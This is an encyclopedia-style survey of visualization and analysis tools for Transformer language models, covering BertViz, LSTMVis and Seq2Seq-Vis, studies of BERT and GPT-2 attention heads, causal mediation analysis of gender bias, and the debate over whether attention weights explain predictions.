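# Visualization and analysis toolkits for language models, from BertViz to TransformerLens

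## What the tools display, and the viewers that came before 2019

Visualization and analysis toolkits for language models display what a model computes between its input and output text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) released several between 2019 and 2021. BertViz draws lines between the words a model connects, and AllenNLP Interpret scores how much each input word mattered to a prediction. The Language Interpretability Tool gathers many analyses on one screen, and Ecco makes some of these analyses available in a coding notebook. Later libraries such as TransformerLens came out of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned. Researchers can use these libraries to change a model's internal values as well as look at them.

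Nearly all of this software is for Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a machine translation system, and it soon became the dominant design in NLP. What a tool can display depends on which quantities exist inside the model, so this section describes those first.

### One sentence through a Transformer

A model that continues the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" well should give "are" a higher probability than "is". To do so, it has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer, singular noun "cabinet".

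A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This example has five. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned in training. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents word order. In the original Transformer, these vectors have 512 coordinates.

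The five vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on every token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it started from (a rescaling step keeps the numbers in range), so a token's vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed. Its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the running total the "residual stream" in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and the later libraries also use that name.

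After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of "cabinet" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. If the model predicts correctly, "are" gets the highest probability.

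The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the original model. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divides by the square root of *d*, and puts the scores through softmax. Written out, the attention weight that the token at position *i* gives to the token at position *j* is

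$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of the token at position *i*, $k_1$ to $k_N$ are the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and *d* is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.

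As an invented example, suppose that *d* = 64 and the query of "cabinet" has dot products of 8, 24, 0, 0 and 8 with the keys of the five tokens. Dividing by the square root of 64 gives 1, 3, 0, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.10, 0.73, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10. The head then adds up the five value vectors using these weights, with 73% of the weight on "keys". An attention viewer draws the weights but usually leaves out the values. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weights alone don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a token with a large weight contributes very little if its value vector is tiny.

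The square root is there to help training, which relies on gradients. A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number alone rose by a tiny amount. Training computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to its learned weights and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the coordinates of queries and keys vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so vectors with more coordinates tend to give larger scores. In the example, softmax without the division would put more than 0.999999 of the attention weight on "keys". A small change in the scores would then barely change the attention weights, leaving gradients near zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such vanishing gradients hurt unscaled attention, and they divided by the square root of *d* to prevent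 them.

A researcher can also take the gradient of an output, such as the score of "are", with respect to the embedding of each input token. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to "keys" or to "cabinet", and the saliency methods in AllenNLP Interpret build on it.

The feed-forward part multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each coordinate (in the original model, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The coordinates of the longer vector are the neurons, 2,048 per layer in the original model. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these, but in tool builders' papers it can mean a coordinate of almost any vector in the model.

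### BERT, GPT-2 and 384 patterns

Two Transformers were the standard examples for the early tools. The first was Google's BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model to predict 15% of the tokens in each text, chosen at random. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a placeholder, which let the model use the words on both sides without seeing the answer. Because the placeholder would never appear in later use, they replaced the other chosen tokens with random ones or left them unchanged. They also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source text, which is why it accepts sentence pairs.

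OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, predicts the next token, as in the example of the keys. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the formula, *N* is the length of the whole input for BERT and equals *i* for GPT-2 (Vig, 2019, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*). When a head's attention is drawn as a grid with one row per token, a BERT head can fill every square, while half of a GPT-2 grid stays empty. GPT-2 writes text, whereas BERT users normally added an output layer and trained the model a little further (fine-tuning) for a task such as classifying sentences or finding answers in a passage.

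The architecture is otherwise much the same, and in both cases there are far too many attention weights and activations to print. BERT-Large, the larger of the two main versions, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which Vig counts as 384 separate attention patterns for a single input. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each pattern is a grid of 400 weights, for a total of 153,600. The feed-forward parts add 4,096 neurons per layer, or 98,304 activations for each token. All of these values change when the user edits a word. Printed figures were impractical for studying this much data, so readers needed software that could compute the weights on request and let them pick a layer and a head.

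### Heat maps in print

These pictures are older than the Transformer. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace the plotting of a language network's activations back to Jeffrey Elman's work around 1990, and attention pictures began with machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems had encoded the source sentence as one vector of fixed length, and quality fell as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that computes a new set of weights over the English words for every French word it produces. The paper shows these weights as a grid, with English across and French down, and each square shaded from black for 0 to white for 1. The white squares mostly follow the diagonal, but they run backwards at "European Economic Area" because French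 puts "zone" first. The figure shows only four sentences, though three were drawn at random from test sentences of moderate length, which guards against picking flattering cases.

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) went further and used attention grids to compare designs. It showed grids from three kinds of attention beside the correct word alignment. The patterns were less sharp than those of Bahdanau and colleagues, possibly because English to German is the harder translation.

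Heat maps of this kind had two advantages that later viewers lack. Each sentence pair had only one grid, and a bilingual reader could check it, knowing which French word translates which English one. A Transformer has a grid for every head in every layer, and nobody can say in advance which words a given head should connect.

Vaswani and colleagues offered interpretability as a possible side benefit of the transformer and printed some attention patterns in an appendix. In one, several heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads link "its" very sharply to a few earlier words, and the caption describes them as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", the matching of a pronoun with what it refers to. The caution is warranted, since every example comes from the fifth of six encoder layers, and the encoder alone has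 48 heads. The pictures show that some heads have patterns a linguist would recognize, but not how common such heads are or whether the translation depends on them.

Llion Jones, one of the paper's authors, was responsible for the visualizations, and Google released his 2017 viewer publicly in Tensor2Tensor, its code library for the Transformer. The viewer overlays the heads of one layer in a single drawing, with a colour for each head. Jones built it for translation models, which have an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. BERT has only an encoder and GPT-2 only a decoder, so the viewer fitted neither. The earliest BertViz was largely an adaptation of Jones's viewer. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) describes extending it to BERT and GPT-2 and adding two further views.

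### LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

A separate line of tools developed around recurrent networks, the main design for text before the Transformer. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a vector after each; the LSTM is the variant that handles long stretches of text best. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* to find out what the coordinates of that vector track. (They call each coordinate a "hidden state", a term most writers use for the whole vector.) They first tried a heat map but dropped it because it scaled badly and drew attention to which coordinates were neighbours, although their order is arbitrary. The released tool draws each coordinate as a line running along the text.

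In LSTMVis, the user marks a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The program picks out the coordinates that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase, and the user can also require that they be below it on the word before or after. The program then searches a large body of text for other stretches where the same coordinates are high, ranks them by overlap and lists the top 50. The user has to work out what these stretches have in common.

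On a toy language of nested brackets, the method found coordinates that were high only at the fourth level of nesting. On newspaper text, marking "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, though the network had been trained only to predict the next word. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that a tool like theirs supplies clues but cannot confirm a hypothesis, so they checked the result outside the tool. They computed the same on-off patterns for all the noun and verb phrases in an annotated collection and found that the noun phrases separated from the verb phrases. They also reported that the plot becomes hard to read above some 500 coordinates, and that in ordinary text single coordinates seldom had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas.

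They also published usage figures, which is rare. About 5,600 people visited the site in the first week after the release in June 2016, but only around 10% of users tried the online demo, mostly with the datasets from the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool rather than research done with it, though some outside researchers did use it, including a group studying vague language in privacy policies.

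Much the same team followed with *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a debugger for translation models. It splits translation into five stages: encoding the source, decoding the words so far, attention between the two, prediction of the next word, and a search that keeps a handful of the best partial translations. Its main example is a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model left out the word "dunkel" (dark) and produced "when it gets to the streets".

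The user goes through the stages in turn. For the encoder, the tool looks up the training examples whose internal vectors lie closest to the one for "dunkel"; nearly all contain words for darkness, so that stage seems sound. A strong attention link runs to "dunkel" at the right moment. In the prediction stage, "to" scores only slightly higher than "dark". The fault appears in the search tree, where "dark" never made the shortlist. The user then clicks on "dark" to force it into the output, and the rest of the translation comes out correctly. This last step is more useful than the other four because it tests the search by changing one thing and watching the result, while the earlier displays only make the search a plausible cause. The same interface also lets a user overwrite attention weights. However, the session is the paper's own worked example, and the study of feedback from real users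 was left for later.

Strobelt and colleagues had to extend OpenNMT, the translation software their tool ran on, to access its vectors and to impose words and weights on it. Users most often asked for support for other frameworks. Strobelt and colleagues end the paper by calling for open models "with hooks for observation *and* modification of model internals". A hook is a piece of code attached to a named point in a model, where it can read or change the values passing through.

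### A workshop, a conference track and a shared library

Research on analysing neural networks for language had an audience by October 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject took place at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Visualizing saliency and attention was one well-represented approach among several. Two submissions tried to derive grammatical trees from the Transformer's attention weights. The best paper award, however, went to a study of subject-verb agreement after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to read singular or plural from a network's hidden states. Where the probe was wrong, they adjusted the hidden states towards the right answer, which improved the network's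 own predictions.

Belinkov and Glass singled out the same study in their survey that winter because most analysis work showed only that something inside a network correlated with a linguistic property, not that the network used it. They also wrote that researchers rarely evaluated visualizations beyond a few hand-picked examples, and that it was not yet clear how useful visualizations would be.

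The conferences also have system demonstration tracks, which take short papers about working programs. Attention viewers had begun to appear there before BertViz. One at EMNLP in 2017 let users change the attention of a translation model. Another in 2018 was for models that do reading comprehension or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Tool builders still lacked a common set of models. LSTMVis worked around this by having users export their network's values to files, while Seq2Seq-Vis was tied to OpenNMT. The company Hugging Face supplied a common set with the library described in *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019). The library, inspired in part by Tensor2Tensor, puts BERT, GPT-2 and many other models behind one programming interface, so switching models takes little more than changing a name. By mid-2020 its online hub held 2,097 models from users. The code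 for each model deliberately stays close to the original implementation so that people can take it apart. The *Transformers documentation* also lists features added for research on BERT's inner workings: a user can retrieve every hidden state, the attention weights of every head, and the heads' outputs with their gradients. A viewer written for this interface would work on whatever models were popular at the time, and a model's page on the hub could link directly to exBERT, an attention viewer that appeared in 2019.

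## BertViz: looking at attention heads

Vig, then at the Palo Alto Research Center, presented BertViz in the system demonstrations at ACL, a main NLP conference, in July 2019. The user loads a model in a coding notebook and types a sentence, and BertViz draws the model's attention weights for that sentence. Its three views show one layer, the whole model, and the calculations inside a single head.

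### The attention-head view

This view closely follows Llion Jones's viewer. It lists the sentence's tokens in two columns, left and right, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. Stronger lines show larger attention weights. The user picks a layer and one or more of its heads, and can select a token to see only the lines that start from it. For sentence pairs in BERT, the user can also show only the lines that run from one sentence to the other.

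Vig demonstrated the view on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head links each word to the one before it, and another spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier words. Other heads pick out particular kinds of words, such as list items, verbs or acronyms. Vig saw similar patterns in these heads with other inputs but did not count how often they occurred.

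The main example concerns gender bias. Vig gave GPT-2 the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. The model produced "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", which implies that "she" is the nurse. When Vig replaced "She" with "He", the model produced "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", so "he" is apparently the doctor. Vig then displayed a head that seems to match pronouns with the nouns they refer to. In this head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". In an earlier paper on the tool, from April 2019, Vig suggested that finding and manipulating the neurons that encode gender in this head might make it possible to control the bias.

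The attention pattern fits the text that GPT-2 wrote, but the picture can't show that the pattern caused the text. GPT-2 small has 143 other heads, and Vig did not test whether changing this head's weights would change the continuation, an experiment that came a year later.

### The model view

The model view is a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to show the tokens, but their shapes are easy to tell apart. Horizontal stripes mean each token attends to itself, and a triangle means all tokens attend to the first one. A few sharp lines suggest a head that links specific words. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the tokens.

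Vig's use case here is paraphrase detection, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The relevant heads are those that connect one sentence to the other, since they could show which words the model matches. For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug", these heads have a cross-hatched shape in the grid. One is head 0 in layer 3 (BertViz counts from 0). The pictures come from the general pretrained BERT, before any fine-tuning for paraphrase detection, so a researcher can use them to choose heads to investigate, but not to determine which heads a paraphrase detector would rely on.

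The April paper reports that many GPT-2 thumbnails showed all the attention on the first token, a pattern that is hard to notice without seeing many heads side by side. Vig took this to be a null pattern, which a head produces when the sentence contains nothing of the kind it responds to. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere. Vig suggested giving the model a dedicated empty position for this, which might not improve its performance but would make the pictures easier to read.

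### The neuron view

The third view, the neuron view, shows how a head calculates its attention weights. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of a query or key vector, and each vector has 64 of them in the models Vig displayed. The user selects a token, and the view shows its query, the key of every token it can attend to, the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the query with each key, the dot product and the resulting weight. Positive numbers are blue and negative ones orange, with stronger colours for larger magnitudes.

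An invented head with only four coordinates is enough to follow the steps. Suppose that the text is "the tall tree" and the query of "tree" is (1, 2, −1, 2). The three keys then give these results:

| Token | Key | Query × key, by coordinate | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| tall | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, −1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
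| tree | (1, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, −1, 4) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |

Attention falls with distance from "tree", and the column of products shows why. The first three coordinates add the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't affect the softmax weights. The decline comes entirely from the fourth coordinate, whose contribution differs between tokens. Halving the query's fourth coordinate from 2 to 1 would change the weights to about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, a slower decline.

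Vig found a head of this kind in GPT-2 small, head 10 in layer 1, whose attention decays steadily with distance. Its query vectors are nearly the same for all tokens except the first, which suggests that its attention depends little on what the words are. The query-key products shrink with distance at only a few of the 64 positions in these vectors, and these positions appear to cause most of the decay. Vig proposed that changing the values there could lengthen or shorten the stretch of text the head draws on, with a longer stretch for a scientific text than for a children's story. This remained a proposal because BertViz could only display the values, and Vig listed letting users edit attention and neurons as future work.

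The neuron view is also the hardest to apply to new models. Hugging Face's library supplies the attention weights that the other two views need, but not the queries and keys that the neuron view needs, so Vig had to modify the model code. According to *BertViz*'s PyPI page, the neuron view still works only with special versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

### Asking what a head does

A user of BertViz types a sentence and looks at the attention pattern of a chosen head. The pattern can suggest what the head does, but it may be specific to that sentence, and checking more sentences by eye is slow. Two papers at the 2019 BlackboxNLP workshop examined what heads do across whole collections of text.

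*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analysed all 144 attention heads of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. The analysis began with 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. On average, four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph in BERT's input. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, its two separators would get only about 1/64 of it.

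Clark and colleagues found that separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. We would expect them to attend more broadly if they gathered information about the whole passage for other heads to use. In heads with a clear function, words to which the function doesn't apply attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore suspected that the separator is a default target for attention when a head's function doesn't apply, much like the first token in GPT-2. To check, they computed the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for the separator were very small, so giving it slightly more or less attention would hardly affect the output.

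They then tested how well each head could identify grammatical relations without further training. For every word, they took the other word with the most attention as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. They checked these predictions against the annotations in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, set to the best value for each relation.

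| Relation | Best head's accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the", "a") and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun used as a modifier and the main noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

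Each row gives the best of 144 heads, so small leads over the baseline mean little, but the lead of almost 47 points for direct objects is far too large to be due to chance. No head does well on grammar as a whole. Some specialize in particular relations, but for other relations even the best head barely beats the baseline.

Another head, in layer 5, matched later mentions of a person or thing with earlier ones. Its matches were correct 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for a repeated main word and 69% for a system with four hand-written rules. Clark and colleagues also trained a probe that combined all the heads, using word vectors from another source. It found the right grammatical partner for 77% of words. The same probe scored 30% on the attention of a BERT whose layers had random weights, which indicates that most of the grammatical information comes from training.

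Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did similar work on GPT-2 small. They sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and used 10,000 of the sentences for the statistics. The null pattern from the model view was very common. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and for some heads over 97% did. They excluded this attention from the other calculations.

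For each part of speech, they computed the share of a head's attention that goes to words of that kind. Nouns get 43% of the attention of one head in layer 9, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. The five heads that most favour determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that most favour proper nouns are in the last three. To compare attention with grammar, they used the measure

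$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight as before, the sums run over all pairs of tokens in all sentences, and dep(*i*, *j*) is 1 if tokens *i* and *j* stand in a grammatical relation and 0 otherwise. Alignment is highest in the middle layers.

The head with the highest alignment score, 0.42, attends to the previous token, whatever the words are. It gets this score because neighbouring tokens in these texts have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Inferring a head's function from a score or a picture can therefore be misleading. Vig and Belinkov caught the problem because they had also measured how much each head's pattern varies from sentence to sentence, and this one barely varied.

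They also ranked the 100,000 sentences by the largest attention weight each produced in a given head, and read the top ones. One head in layer 10 links an unfinished acronym to the part of the full name that supplies its next letters. Another, in layer 11, links a comma to the place name before it, which probably helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that follows. But most heads in this sample had more than one type of pattern among their top sentences, so describing each by a single function would be too simple.

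BertViz played little part in the measurements of either study. Clark and colleagues give no sign of having used it. They cite Vig's April paper only as related work that "does not perform quantitative analysis", and Clark's code repository for the study, *attention analysis*, provides separate scripts and notebooks. Vig and Belinkov present the three views in the first half of their paper and use them for single sentences, but they calculated the statistics with Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 and a separate grammar tagger. At most, BertViz supplied ideas for what to count, most clearly in the study co-written by Vig, who created BertViz.

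### From the "nurse" head to an experiment

By then, researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Studying attention across large collections of text does not settle the question, because a head can follow grammar without affecting the output. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) returned to gender bias and intervened in the model. Sebastian Gehrmann had worked on LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, and Yonatan Belinkov was again a co-author.

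Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect through a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin, the mediator, may affect the disease too. In a language model, changing the wording corresponds to changing the treatment, and the mediator is an attention head or a neuron. Unlike a doctor with a patient, a researcher can test the same sentence under every treatment as often as needed.

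For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues measured bias as *y*, the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype ("he") divided by the probability of the stereotypical word ("she"). In their example, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises *y* to about 13.1.

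Let $y_{a,b}$ stand for this ratio when the model reads version *a* of the text while the mediator has the value it would take for version *b*, with 0 for the original and 1 for the changed text. The three effects are averages over all prompts:

$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{1,1}}{y_{0,0}} - 1\right], \quad \text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{1,0}}{y_{0,0}} - 1\right], \quad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{0,1}}{y_{0,0}} - 1\right]$$

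The total effect for the nurse is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect comes from running the model on the original sentence with one component set to its value from the changed sentence. Later work calls this activation patching.

The test of heads used sentences close to Vig's 2019 example. One is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the other. The changed version replaces "she" with "he". The main set was Winobias, a collection of sentences for testing gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. The total effect on Winobias was 0.25 in GPT-2 small, 0.07 in a copy of that model with random weights, and 1.05 in the largest GPT-2. These figures exclude sentences where the effect was weak or reversed. For GPT-2 small, 87 of 160 sentences remained, and the effect on all 160 was only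 about 0.12.

A few heads, concentrated in the middle layers, accounted for most of the indirect effect. Intervening on 10 well-chosen heads changed the ratio as much as intervening on all 144, partly because many of the others reduce the effect. The others are therefore not necessarily inactive. The first six heads that the selection procedure chose were all in layers 4 and 5.

Head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had picked out by eye in 2019, was among the three heads with the largest effects, so the visual finding held up. It attends to the person who fits the stereotype. But a head that attends to the words after that person also ranked highly in the experiment, as did one that attends to the person who does not fit the stereotype. Someone browsing for heads that match pronouns with nouns could easily miss the one that attends to the words after the noun.

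To study neurons, defined here as the coordinates of the hidden state at the profession word, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the full effect, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Changing neurons one at a time and summing the effects gave only 4.0, while changing all of them together, which amounts to replacing the word, gave 112.3. For heads, the sum came within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model they tried. Studying one component at a time, as BertViz encourages users to do, is therefore much more reliable for heads than for neurons, at least on this task.

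The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in two other models that predict the next word. Results for BERT and its relatives were mixed. BERT has no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens, and in the large version the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another.

Vig and colleagues ran the interventions with separate code. Attention visualization has since kept the role it had in these papers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes it as a source of plausible hypotheses and treats causal intervention as necessary to establish which components drive a model's computations.

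### Use today

BertViz is still popular. Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page, using data from the code-hosting site GitHub, listed 8,073 stars (bookmarks by users) and 882 forks (copies for further development) on June 1, 2026. DepScope, a package tracker, lists 3,101 downloads a week on its *bertviz* page. Neither figure measures how many people use the tool for research, and the downloads include automatic installations. In November 2026, Karimi and Rezaeian included BertViz in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, a review of tools for language processing and bioinformatics, but cautioned that attention weights may not faithfully represent a model's reasoning.

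Some recent work uses BertViz much as it was used in 2019. *MechBERT*, a 2025 paper on language models for materials science, compares the attention heads of ordinary BERT with those of a specialized model on one sentence from the engineering literature. In BERT, the word "tensile" attends mostly to its neighbours, while in the specialized model it attends strongly to mentions of tensile properties. The paper presents this as a comparison of how well the models understand scientific terms, but a single example with no intervention is weak evidence for that.

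The current documentation is more careful. PyPI lists version 1.4.1, whose head and model views work with most Hugging Face models but may run slowly on long texts. The documentation describes no function for changing a model's attention or neurons. It warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly, and refers users to the Language Interpretability Tool and Ecco if they want to know how the input affected the output.

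## exBERT and the dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

The warning in BertViz's documentation reflects a dispute that began a few months before Vig presented the tool. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words a model attends to most are the ones that led to its prediction, and found that often they are not. When a display highlights one word in a movie review, a reader can therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that this word led the model to classify the review as it did.

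### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's main model is an LSTM that reads a text in both directions and computes a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives every hidden state a weight, and the output layer classifies the text from the weighted sum. Because each word has one weight, the weights look like importance scores. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they would agree with other measures of importance, and changing them would change the output.

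"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with two other scores of each word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with attention held fixed, and the change in output after deleting the word. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For IMDb movie reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. When the task was to sort newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and deletion scores generally agreed with each other much better than with attention.

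Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the cause. A word's hidden state can hold information from the whole text, so a weight on that state isn't really a weight on the word. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 for the movie reviews and 0.81 for hospital records of anemia patients.

They then shuffled the attention weights at random, which often barely changed the output, even where one word had received most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was", but the model gives the review a score of 0.01, a near-certain negative, with either set.

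An invented example shows how this can happen. The output layer in effect multiplies each hidden state's contribution by its attention weight and adds the results. Suppose "waste" contributes −4, "movie" contributes 1, and "was" also contributes −4 because its hidden state reflects the tone of the sentence. With weights of 0.90 on "waste" and 0.05 on each of the other two words, the total is −3.75. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "was" does not change the total.

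Some predictions did depend on the attention weights. When the model found diabetes in a hospital record, changing these weights usually changed the prediction, probably because only a few words in the record indicate the disease.

Jain and Wallace did not test Transformers, and they acknowledged this limit. Overwriting the only attention weights in a small classifier is a very different experiment from changing one of BERT's 144 heads. But their explanation for the weak agreement also applies to Transformers, whose hidden states mix information from several words after the first layer. A thick line to "nurse" in BertViz therefore represents attention to the vector at that position, which may hold much more than the word "nurse".

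### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. The part of the model that computes the weights is trained together with the other parts. Jain and Wallace had replaced its output separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

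They proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's yes-or-no classification tasks. They first fixed all the attention weights at the same value to see whether the model needed attention at all. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On hockey versus baseball, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and on a set of news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The hockey and baseball posts had also produced Jain and Wallace's weakest correlations. On diabetes, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

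*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) supports this point with a wider range of tasks. In its experiments, attention weights correlated with importance measures only where the model's prediction depended on attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied widely between runs, which made the large differences Jain and Wallace had found for this group less remarkable. On short movie-review sentences, the weights stayed quite stable.

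In another test, they imposed attention weights on a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should improve this network's predictions too. The table lists the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
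| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, attention weights from the ordinary LSTM performed better than those the simple network learned itself, though by less than one point on the review sentences. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words matter.

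The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the remaining test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. For the prediction $\hat{y}$ and attention weights $\alpha$ of the adversary (*a*) and the base model (*b*), training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

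TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the two sets of attention weights, and a larger λ makes training favor moving the weights further apart. Models with similar predictions but different attention weights exist for all four datasets, but on most of them the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's experiment without changing the predictions.

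The complete IMDb adversary from the table has an F1 of 0.905, equal to the original model's. But the simple network does worse with the adversary's attention weights than with equal weights. Presumably the adversarial LSTM carries sentiment over to the hidden states of uninformative words and attends to those. This result supports both sides of the dispute, because ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, but a model can predict just as well without doing so.

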